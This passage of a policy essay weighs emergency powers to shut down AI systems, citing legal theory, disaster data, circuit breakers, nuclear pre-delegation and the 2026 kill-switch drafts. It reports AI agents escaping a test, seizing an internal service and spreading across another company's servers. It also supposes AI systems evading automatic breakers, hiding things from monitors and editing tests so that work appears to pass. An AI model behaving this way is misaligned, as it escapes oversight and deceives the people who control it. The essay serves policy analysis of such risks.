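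Gross gives an example from the early United States. George Little, a naval captain, seized a ship on the president's instructions, which went further than Congress had allowed. In 1804 the Supreme Court held the seizure illegal and made Little pay damages. Congress later reimbursed him. The seizure remained illegal, but Little did not bear the cost of an act his country thought justified. Gross wants officials to be unsure whether they will get such relief, because the uncertainty makes them think hard before they break the law.

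The model's appeal is that it leaves no standing emergency power for a later government to abuse. Gross fears that measures adopted for a crisis become a lasting part of ordinary law. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule think critics have not shown why emergency measures would generally become permanent. They also respond to the worry that frightened governments make bad policy, noting that fear can make people attend to a real danger.

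The model has a practical weakness in AI emergencies, because an official who telephones a data centre usually needs the people there to obey, whereas a captain with a warship could seize a vessel without legal authority. The data centre's lawyers may well say to ignore an order that has no legal force, particularly if stopping the system would break contracts with customers. The model also depends on openness, and the facts of an AI emergency may stay secret for years. Gross concedes that the American government now almost always pays for its officials when they are sued over violations of constitutional rights, which removes much of the uncertainty he relies on.

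The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, who wants emergency action to stay under the law, argued in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that legislatures and courts can design procedures that suit an emergency and still let someone test what the government has done. He warned against "grey holes", where legal checks exist but are so weak that the government can do much as it likes. He thinks these are worse than having no law at all, because they make arbitrary action look lawful. A shutdown law could easily create one by letting a court review an order but not see the evidence for it.

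The value of late review depends partly on how courts have acted in past emergencies. Posner says that American courts put almost no limits on the executive for at least the first five to seven years of the conflict with al Qaeda. Cole (2003), in *Judging the Next Emergency*, accepts that courts often fail the people before them during a crisis, but argues that their later judgments limit what governments can do in the next one. Those judgments would be useful if AI emergencies keep happening, but much less so if the first serious abuse is a power seizure, since the people who carried it out might control the courts by the time of the next case. Late review can work only if the reviewer is still independent, so an order that could weaken the courts or the legislature needs someone else's consent before it takes effect.

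### Stronger powers and disaster deaths

All four steps of the argument assume that an executive with more power will respond better. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this on natural disasters, which governments cannot invent. They examined up to 1,511 cases from up to 122 countries, each case covering one country in one year between 1990 and 2011. They counted a disaster if it affected at least one person in a thousand.

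Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six points. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it, and on what grounds. The other three measure the powers a declaration gives the government, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. They then compared deaths across countries and years, allowing for the number of people affected, population, income, type of government, region and several other factors.

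Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power had more deaths in disasters. The coefficient on the index of powers was 0.807, with a standard error of 0.296. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 16 per cent more deaths, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 29 per cent. Most of the effect came from the power to suspend rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to extend their power, at the expense of rescue efforts.

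The results on speed are less clear. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no significant effect on deaths overall. When the economists looked at each rule for declaring an emergency separately, less need for approval was associated with slightly fewer deaths, as the trade-off argument predicts, but the result was weak and only bordered on significance outside the rich countries of the OECD. Broader grounds for declaring an emergency were associated with more deaths. In a further test on sudden disasters such as earthquakes and floods, easier declaration was also associated with more deaths. The study therefore gives some support for removing approvals that waste time, but no support for making the grounds vague.

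The main finding is hard to interpret because the link between powers and deaths was the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. If the powers themselves cause deaths, the link should be stronger when a declaration has brought them into force. Perhaps some governments act as if they had declared an emergency, as Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest. But countries with generous emergency clauses may also differ from others in ways the study could not measure, such as how well their officials do their jobs.

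Natural disasters also differ from AI emergencies in that no order can stop an earthquake, while an order to a data centre might stop whatever is causing the harm. A power to censor newspapers does little to help people trapped under rubble, so its failure to save lives is not very surprising. The findings are therefore a reason to be suspicious of broad powers that have little to do with the danger, but they are much weaker evidence about a narrow power to stop a particular AI system for a day.

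### Is a standing power worth having?

The claim that delay does more harm than abuse is the hardest to settle. Posner argues that people fear an out-of-control executive too much. Presidents want to win elections, he says, and although they can hide how they fight terrorism, they cannot hide whether attacks succeed. The visibility of results offers less protection with AI. If an official secretly shuts a data centre and nothing terrible follows, the public cannot tell whether the order prevented a disaster or there was never any danger.

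The record of emergency declarations is not very reassuring either. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) examined 853 declarations around the world and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. However, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, and also where the constitution's emergency provisions were more permissive. Many unlawful declarations fall far short of a seizure of power, but some emergencies precede a democracy's decline.

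In a simple model, the disagreement depends on how the yearly benefit of a standing power compares with the expected yearly harm from its abuse. The benefit is the number of real emergencies in which the power makes a difference, multiplied by the harm that acting quickly averts in each. The expected harm is the chance that someone abuses the power in a given year, multiplied by the harm the abuse would do. This includes only abuse that wouldn't happen without the standing power, since Goitein shows that presidents sometimes claim emergency powers that no law gives them.

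Suppose that the power makes a difference once in ten years and averts $20 billion of harm each time, for an average benefit of $2 billion a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an abuse that does $100 billion of harm, for an expected cost of $1 billion a year. That chance is plausible, since if officials used the power once a decade and 13 per cent of uses were unlawful, an unlawful use would occur in about 1.3 per cent of years. On these numbers the power is worth having, because its expected benefit is twice its expected cost.

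We can also add one very large harm to each side of the calculation. One is a catastrophe that only a fast order can prevent, and the other is a seizure of power that only this emergency power makes possible. We assume that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 trillion. Nobody can really put a price on losing a democracy, but the calculation requires a common unit.

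| Assumptions | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases only | $2 billion | $1 billion | +$1 billion |
| Catastrophe and power seizure added, each 1 in 1,000 | $12 billion | $11 billion | +$1 billion |
| Power seizure 2 in 1,000, catastrophe 1 in 1,000 | $12 billion | $21 billion | −$9 billion |
| Catastrophe 2 in 1,000, power seizure 1 in 1,000 | $22 billion | $11 billion | +$11 billion |

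Once the rare cases are included, the ordinary ones hardly affect the total. The power can look excellent or terrible depending on whether one of two probabilities is 1 in 1,000 or 2 in 1,000, and we have no evidence that could distinguish those values. People who disagree about emergency powers may simply be imagining different disasters. The model also leaves out honest mistakes, which would somewhat lower the power's value.

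This calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether to have the power at all. In the second row of the table, the yearly benefit is $12 billion and the yearly cost is $11 billion, for a net benefit of $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance of every kind of abuse would cut the cost to $5.5 billion. If it caused no delay, as with an expiry date, the net benefit would rise to $6.5 billion. If it caused a delay that lost a quarter of the $12 billion, the net benefit would still be $3.5 billion. The safeguard would reduce the net benefit only if the delay lost more than about 46 per cent of the $12 billion.

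A safeguard that takes no time is worth having if it reduces abuse at all and doesn't make officials hesitate. People can agree on this even if they disagree completely about the odds of a catastrophe. An expiry date is the obvious candidate, and the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman would strengthen it by requiring a larger majority for each renewal.

When a safeguard does take time, whether the delay matters depends largely on how much time officials have to respond. Waiting ten minutes for a second signature would hardly matter in a theft of model weights that takes two hours, but could use up nearly all the time available in one that takes 13 minutes. A law could avoid this delay by letting the first official's order take effect immediately and expire within an hour unless a second official signs it.

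## Deciding in advance who may act

A single official's order can take effect at once only if the law already says which official may give it. An official with this pre-delegated authority must still judge whether the law's conditions are met, and answer for that judgment afterwards.

A plan gives nobody any new rights. Before the Second World War, every British government department kept manuals with checklists and staffing rosters for jobs such as evacuation and rationing. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes this "War Book" and notes that Britain gave up the practice in 2004. The manuals gave officials no legal power to make a shipowner hand over a ship. For that, the government needed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, which Parliament passed in a single day in August 1939.

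That Act went well beyond pre-delegation. It let ministers make whatever regulations they thought necessary for public safety and the defence of the realm, and about a week later they gave the Home Secretary power to detain people without trial. Parliament's main check on them was an expiry clause: the Act lapsed after a year unless both Houses asked to extend it. Powers this broad cover emergencies that nobody foresaw, but it is very hard to show that a minister has exceeded them.

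At the other extreme, an automatic rule leaves nobody any discretion. For example, a data centre could automatically close its outside connection whenever outgoing traffic passes a set limit. This works even if no official is awake, but it also closes the connection when the traffic is only a backup, because no official can make an exception.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

The best-known automatic rules of this kind are in finance. After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in a day, American stock exchanges adopted rules that halt all trading when prices fall too far. The current rules measure how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

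| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 per cent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Computers monitor the index, and when it falls past a set threshold, every exchange in the country stops trading shares at the same time. On March 16, 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index fell past the 7 per cent threshold within seconds of the opening bell, and trading halted immediately. Exchanges and regulators had argued over the thresholds years before.

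The breakers are also hard to abuse. They stop trading for everyone, so no official can use them against an opponent, and the shorter halts end automatically after 15 minutes.

The weakness of circuit breakers is that someone has to guess the right thresholds. When U.S. stocks plunged on May 6, 2010, the market-wide breakers did not trip, because the rules then required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow and it fell only about 9 per cent. Regulators approved the present thresholds in 2012. A threshold that everyone knows can also change how people behave. China introduced breakers on January 4, 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and closure for the day after a 7 per cent fall. They closed the market that day and again on January 7, after less than 15 minutes of trading. Investors who feared being locked in had probably rushed to sell before the next halt. The regulator suspended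 the scheme after four trading days.

An AI system that found out how much traffic makes an automatic breaker close the connection could deliberately copy itself just below that rate. Gruetzemacher would therefore use automatic breakers mainly for accidents, in which nothing is working against the responders. One example is thousands of AI agents reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow, as trading programs do in a market crash. Separating the agents ends the problem, and operators can reconnect them once they understand what went wrong. Against a system that resists, Gruetzemacher wants people to choose each step deliberately, with no quick reset.

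OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports the distinction. After its responders repaired the service that the agents had taken over and let the tests resume, the agents found another way out in less than two days. A breaker built for a quick reset would have failed in the same way. But Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary, and the July agents arguably resembled both. They were trying to get the answers to a test and showed no sign of seeking power, yet they kept working around the barriers. It might be safest to treat any system as an adversary once it has got past a barrier that people had just repaired.

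False alarms also limit what a breaker can safely do. Anthropic found three real incidents in 141,006 test runs. A breaker that wrongly stopped one run in a thousand would have produced about 141 false stops while catching, at best, those three. That would hardly matter for tests, which engineers can restart, but the same error rate would be intolerable for a breaker that cut off a region's internet. Gruetzemacher accepts this and thinks breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. Some of the "national circuit breakers" in the framework, such as a regulator's authority to order emergency shutdowns across whole sectors, are not really automatic, because someone has to decide to use them.

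### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

In May 1957 President Eisenhower approved an arrangement that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons without a new order from him. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. They covered a nuclear attack on the United States or on major American forces abroad, and applied only if there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or whoever was acting in his place. The concern was that a Soviet attack might destroy Washington in its first minutes, and if only the president could order retaliation, killing him would prevent it.

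Under the instructions, commanders had to make sure they did not assume this authority through accident or misinformation. Outsiders could not easily check whether commanders could do this, because the arrangement was secret. During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson insisted that decisions on nuclear weapons must rest with the president, while a version of the delegation was still in force. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the first documentary proof of the delegation in 1998 and the instructions themselves in 2001.

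Insiders had found problems much earlier. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that the admiral in charge had passed similar authority down to subordinates, and that radio contact between Hawaii and Washington regularly failed for part of the day. Ordinary bad weather could therefore meet one of the two conditions for using the weapons. In January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president.

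In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a commander would need a code as well as permission. The protection such locks give still depends on the people who manage them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command later set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

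No commander ever used the authority, but that is only mildly reassuring because the attack it was meant for never came. The delegation solved the problem of speed, but the authority spread to more people than the president had chosen, and secrecy kept out anyone who might have objected. An AI shutdown law could avoid both faults fairly easily. It could forbid the named official to pass the power on, and the government could publish who holds it and on what conditions, even if the technical details of a shutdown stay secret.

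The law should also make it unlikely that the condition "nobody could be reached" is met by accident. Suppose the official must first ring three people at the same time, and each of them answers within ten minutes four times out of five. If their chances of answering are independent, all three will fail to answer less than once in a hundred attempts, but they may not be independent if the incident has taken down the telephone network. Gruetzemacher's framework requires higher approval for each more damaging step, up to the highest political level for shutting down power and production. But it also suggests that protocols may be needed for taking that last step by default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Such a protocol would let a communications failure help to cause a catastrophe, and would give anyone who wanted an excuse to act alone a reason to cut communications.

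### What governments can prepare without new powers

Most recommendations in the AI preparedness proposals of the past two years would not require anything like this. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues worried that an alarming report might not reach the right people. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why an AI system that is good at AI research is a national security matter. They proposed a government office that would forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in touch with the leading developers and be able to alert the president's advisers. It would also write plans with simple flowcharts and list phone numbers for people at AI companies and at the firms that supply their computing power.

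Emergency phone calls also need protection against impostors. AI can now imitate a voice, so the night manager of a data centre has good reason to doubt a stranger who claims to be from the government and wants the building shut. If they had agreed on a call-back number in advance, the manager could verify a genuine order in a minute or two instead of an hour, and an impostor could not use the procedure against a competitor. Companies and officials also need a way to talk that does not run through the affected network. In July the agents took administrator-level control of one of OpenAI's internal services, and responders who discuss their plans on such a service may be revealing them to the system they are trying to stop.

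Another way to avoid needing emergency power is to limit what AI systems can access and do. Stix and colleagues argue that people do not yet know enough about which abilities lead to loss of control, so they would focus on three things people can control now: where a system is used, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a system that sorts hospital appointments should not be able to rent cloud computers. They also want emergency plans that are easy to carry out, which fits CNAS's call for readiness.

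Some companies commit in advance, through frontier safety policies, to test their models for specified dangerous abilities and to take specified steps if a model has them. Zhang and colleagues compare these policies to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes, and recommend that China make them compulsory. China's emergency law divides a response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and the researchers place the policies in the first two phases. China's official guidelines, updated in September 2025, already sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI adds "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

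Like pre-delegation, these policies settle the response before the pressure starts. Here, however, the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and carries out the response, and it may lose a great deal of money if the result is bad. If the policies were compulsory, a regulator could punish a company that ignored its own red line, but the regulator would need a separate power to stop the model.

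Companies can also report incidents voluntarily, but a government needs a law to require it, and the deadlines in existing rules are too long for the fastest emergencies. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, while New York's law allows 72 hours. Even California's 24-hour deadline for threats to life is nearly twice the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face. A company that waited until any of these deadlines to report an emergency that fast would be telling the government about something that had already happened. A quick phone call from the company's security team, followed by the formal report, would be much more useful.

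### Where new law comes in

Preparation cannot make an unwilling company stop, so the 48-hour halt that Wasil and colleagues recommend may depend on a power to compel it. They do not name the official who would use that power, though they do ask for a clearer division of duties between agencies. They also want government inspectors to work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at nuclear plants, with privileged access to security information. A company could agree to this, but inspectors would have little authority if the company could send them home.

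Britain has gone furthest in discussing what powers might be missing. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, with 34 proposals. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours in a crisis might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, lists the powers the think tank wants in a future AI bill. The government could demand information from AI companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to their models during a crisis. The companies would also have to report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises.

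Britain has some emergency powers that could apply. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, as long as the emergency is serious and the need is urgent. An AI system that was shutting down hospitals would surely qualify. But somebody would have to draft the regulations during the incident, and no government has ever used this part of the Act, so nobody has practised it. A narrow power written in advance would be faster, and safer than a general one because it would allow much less. Neither power could do much about a model on servers in another country, beyond blocking access to it from Britain.

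The British government now seems to be considering both routes. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on a coming review of the 2004 Act. Howse (2026) reported in September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a proposal from the Labour MP, would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort.

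Several governments may have to act together if a system has spread across borders. Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements beforehand but leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until states bring the agreements into force. That makes it easier to agree now, but states would have to settle those questions during the emergency. International bodies can sometimes act sooner. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without waiting for a new treaty.

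| Proposal | Who would act | What would need new law | Main limit on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Federal government, with agencies still to settle their roles | Halting development, compulsory inspectors | Triggers that officials write beforehand |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers first, then governments | Mandatory reporting | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Stix and colleagues | Developers, users and policymakers | Little | Limits on the AI system, none on officials |
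| Zhang and colleagues | Developers, under regulators | Compulsory safety policies and tests | Thresholds that developers set beforehand |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Ministers | Orders to companies, limits on access to models | Use only in a crisis |
| Gruetzemacher | Machines for accidents, people for adversaries | Shutdowns beyond a single company | Higher approval for more damaging steps |

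The last column contains little. These proposals aim mainly to make governments faster and better informed, and pay much less attention to how a government might misuse its new speed. Wasil and colleagues imagine a coup, but one by the leaders of an AI company. Gruetzemacher writes that a recovery that concentrates power would be inadequate, but gives no institution the job of preventing it. Somani and colleagues come closest to an outside check, because the employees they want to protect could also reveal that an emergency was false. That protection would have to cover disclosures about officials as well as employers.

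### Does permission invite use?

Critics of standing powers would say that this gap is the whole problem, because officials will sooner or later use any power they have. Even honest officials have a reason to do so. Someone with no authority to close a data centre cannot be blamed for leaving it open, but once the law gives them that authority, they will have to explain why they didn't act if the alarm turns out to be real. A needless shutdown would waste money but probably not end their career. The border-wall declaration of 2019 shows that a president may also use a standing power when nothing is urgent. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more common where constitutions were more permissive.

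The usual reply is that a government without a prepared power will act anyway, and do it worse. On the morning of September 11, 2001, for example, improvisation made the official response too slow and left an unofficial one almost uncontrolled. According to the 9/11 Commission, it was between about 10:10 and 10:15 that Vice President Cheney gave permission to shoot down hijacked airliners, after the last of them had crashed. The order reached the air defence commanders at 10:31, but they did not pass it to the fighter pilots over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Meanwhile, other fighters were taking off from a nearby base at the request of the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command and without the knowledge of the president or vice president. Their lead pilot had permission to decide whether to fire.

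Later that month the Pentagon disclosed that it had authorized two Air Force generals to order the destruction of a threatening airliner if there was no time to reach the president or the secretary of defense. This was pre-delegation like Eisenhower's, but the public knew about it within weeks. Nobody has shot down an airliner under this authority in the 25 years since. That is evidence, though perhaps weak, against the idea that giving officials a power encourages them to use it. An official may feel that little is at stake in suspending an AI system for a day, and so may hesitate less than a general would before ordering the deaths of two hundred passengers.

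The US government has already improvised on AI. When the Trump administration blocked the release of two Anthropic models in June 2026, Congress had not passed any law on AI shutdowns, and the first draft of the AI Kill Switch Act did not appear until a month later. Evidently the government can still act without a statute on shutdowns, but officials then choose their own legal basis, and no legislature has set conditions for that use.

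Britain's pandemic response complicates both arguments. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 seemed made for such a crisis, but ministers did not use it and imposed the first lockdown mainly under a public health law from 1984. The government considered the 2004 Act a last resort and thought other laws were sufficient. Critics pointed out that those laws also placed fewer constraints on ministers. Under the 2004 Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, while the older law gave ministers at least 28 days before they needed a vote. Having the stricter power did not lead ministers to use it, and its safeguards protected nobody, because a less restricted power was available.

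A legislature that writes a careful shutdown power therefore also has to deal with existing powers that are loosely written. It could make the new law the only lawful way to stop an AI system in an emergency, and bar officials from using general trade, communications or defence powers for the same purpose. Congress tried this with wiretapping in 1978, when it made its new surveillance law and the existing criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of listening in on Americans. In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised surveillance outside those laws, which the *New York Times* revealed four years later. The clause did not stop the president, but it made the breach much easier to prove once the facts were out, and Congress re-enacted it in stronger terms in 2008.

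## What should trigger a government shutdown order

A shutdown law has to state its trigger, meaning the facts that must be present, and the standard of evidence for them, before the named official may act. Lawmakers in Washington and London proposed several triggers in 2026, mostly under the popular name "kill switches". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still dangerously unclear who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The wording of the drafts supports much of this complaint.

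### What a trigger has to settle

Unauthorised copying, which the security team suspects in the 2 a.m. case, is a good trigger to write into law because engineers can look for it in the logs and a court can later check whether it happened. "A threat to national security" is a poor trigger because it is a conclusion, and two honest officials could disagree about it after reading the same logs.

The law must also specify how sure the official has to be that an alarm is real. Suppose a timely order would prevent $5 billion of harm if it is. On a simple cost-benefit view, the order is worth giving when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of the order divided by $5 billion. If suspending one model for a day costs $20 million, any chance above 0.4 per cent is enough. The threshold rises to 4 per cent for closing a shared data centre at a cost of $200 million, and to 40 per cent for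 shutting a whole cloud region at a cost of $2 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why a single standard of evidence can't suit every order.

A rule that allowed a shutdown whenever the chance of disaster reached 0.4 per cent would hardly restrain a dishonest official, because nobody could prove that the chance was lower. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring a specific event that someone can verify afterwards, and by requiring stronger evidence of that event for more damaging orders.

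Somebody also has to establish the facts. The developer has the logs but may understate the problem if it wants to keep its system running. A minister doesn't have that motive but probably can't interpret the logs. The law could require a technical agency to confirm what the system is doing and let the minister decide how to respond. If the agency keeps staff on call and the developer shares its records, this might delay an order by less than an hour.

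A final question is whether harm must have already happened before the government can order a shutdown. Waiting for harm provides better evidence, but it makes the order less useful. The law can instead require an event that tends to come before harm, such as a copy of an AI system appearing on someone else's server. The copy may not have hurt anyone yet, but the order would be based on something that has already happened rather than on a prediction.

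A trigger can be too vague to bind anyone or too narrow to work when people need it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, which President Trump used for the border wall, doesn't define an emergency. The stock market's circuit breakers were too narrow to halt trading during the crash of May 2010.

### The drafts of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after a "covered incident", of which the text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

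- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's name for this is a "loss-of-control scenario".

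None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses) or "other structured testing". The bill also covers only large businesses. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and the company must offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

The British proposals are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects the computer systems behind essential services such as energy and health care. Eleven other MPs, from three parties and one independent, supported clause NC12 by Sobel (2026), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. It would let ministers write regulations giving a Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they deploy. The minister would need reasonable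 grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer system and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and two other peers proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, printed among the amendments in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Clement-Jones also proposed letting AISI, the government's AI testing institute, suspend advanced systems that fail its safety standards. The government's own proposal, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let it order customers of any kind of supplier to stop using a risky product.

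| Draft | Status | Who decides | Trigger | What they may order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A covered incident "has occurred" | Proportionate action, up to shutting the system down | Up to $20 million a day |
| NC12 (UK, Commons) | Debated June 16; the bill went to the Lords without it | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise an important system, with catastrophic risk | Shutdown of data centres or of AI systems they deploy | Criminal offence, no sentence stated |
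| Last-resort clause (UK, Lords) | Tabled; the government rejected the idea in September | Secretary of State | As in NC12, but also covers unreleased systems in data centres | Shutdown of data centres or of widely used AI systems | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| AISI clause (UK, Lords) | Tabled | AISI | A system's abilities put essential services at material risk, and it fails safety standards | Remedial action, including suspension | Left to regulations |
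| Supplier power (UK government) | Tabled by September 4 | Secretary of State | The minister considers that using a product creates, or could create, a national security risk | Customers must stop using, remove or change the product | Financial penalty |

The shutdown clauses have made little progress. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 among about twenty new clauses that the Commons debated together. On October 19 the British government tabled a further amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details would follow in later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment gives ministers very broad discretion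 to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, and that Parliament had about one day to examine it.

### Who decides, and what they can shut off

Klaassen and Frazier's complaint is weakest on who decides, since each draft names an office. The British minister could act alone, while the American Secretary would have to act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult both the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would not need their consent, and consulting them need not take long, but the bill has no rule for what happens if one of them doesn't answer.

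The rules are less clear about what the official may shut off. An American order can go only to "the covered entity at issue", and the action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary could therefore begin by having the company block one user's account. As worded, the British last-resort clauses let a minister who reasonably believes that an AI emergency exists order "data centres" to shut, even if the AI system in question isn't running in them. A real emergency in one building could therefore justify closing another that hosts an opposition newspaper. The regulations could limit orders to data centres running that system, but the same minister would write them.

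The penalties are also weaker than they look. A fine of $20 million a day is almost fifteen times the daily AI revenue of a company earning $500 million a year from AI, but only about 15 per cent for one earning $50 billion. The Secretary can impose the fine only after notice and a hearing, so if a company refuses to comply, it would probably be quicker for the Attorney General to ask a court to enforce the order. The prison sentence in the Lords clause applies when companies neglect their preparations, such as installing shutdown equipment and holding regular exercises. The clause does not expressly make it a crime to disobey the shutdown order itself, so the regulations would have to cover that too.

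### When an order would be justified

Klaassen and Frazier's argument is strongest here. The American bill sensibly uses early events as a trigger. It requires that an incident "has occurred", but only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. The Secretary could therefore act before a disaster, as soon as a system had resisted a shutdown or hidden something from its monitors.

The fourth kind has almost no limits. Suppose a company tells its AI system to repair a faulty program, and the system edits the test so that the program appears to pass. The system has arguably pursued a goal its operator did not intend. The bill gives examples of more serious behaviour, such as disobeying instructions about critical infrastructure or gaining access to its own weights without permission, but the word "including" means other conduct can count too. A Secretary who wanted to act against a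 large AI company could probably find a covered incident most weeks. The requirement of a proportionate response would then be the only real limit.

The bill also sets no standard of evidence. The Secretary must "determine" that an incident has occurred, which could require anything from a strong suspicion to near certainty. The British test of "reasonable grounds to believe" is better because courts know how to apply it, but the British drafts combine it with several other uncertain judgements. If reasonable grounds meant a 30 per cent chance that AI was to blame, and a reasonable likelihood meant a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it was, the minister could close a data centre on a 6 per cent chance of disaster. That might be justified for a short closure, but Parliament should choose such a figure deliberately.

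Some supporters of each draft describe it as preventive. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Clement-Jones wants to halt a runaway system before it can compromise critical infrastructure. The clause, however, requires that some important system is already compromised, though the bill's definition of a compromise includes anything that enables unauthorised access, so an open security hole might be enough.

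The mismatch is worse in the American case. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Ted Lieu's office quotes a supporter who believes the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. But the bill uses "credible risk" in a passage about the shutdown tools that companies may have to maintain. Its section on emergency orders requires that an incident has already occurred.

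### Would the drafts have covered the events of 2026?

The American bill might not cover either of the two events its sponsors say it responds to, the attack on Hugging Face and the government's action in June against two Anthropic models.

OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity test, so a lawyer for the company could argue that everything they did took place within "structured testing". A government lawyer would reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled once the agents were on the open internet. That is the more natural reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments. Settling the dispute could easily take longer than the 13 hours the agents needed to spread across Hugging Face's servers. The sponsors could hardly have planned for this case,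 since the text on Lieu's website is time-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident.

A second difficulty is that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was public and the other was internal. The bill covers companies that sell access to an expensive system. OpenAI clearly does, but the bill leaves some doubt about whether an order could also apply to a system the company has not released. It probably could, since the definition of a covered system depends on its computing cost and not on its release. The bill would not cover a developer that sold nothing and used its best model only for its own research.

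The exclusion for testing is useful because companies deliberately try to make their models lie and resist shutdown to find out whether they will, and they would do this less if each success let the government order a shutdown. But all the incidents that operators disclosed in the summer of 2026 began in tests, so a broad exclusion could leave out the only kind of escape anyone has documented. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion when a system enters a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test.

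The British clauses have no exclusion for testing, but they probably would not have covered the July attack either. Hugging Face does not run an essential service, and catastrophe was not reasonably likely. Of the two versions, NC12 leaves out internal research models because it covers only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The Lords version also covers any system operating from a data centre, but it lets the minister shut down an AI system directly only if that system is widely used. To stop a secret research model, the minister would have to close the whole data centre, which would be far more damaging.

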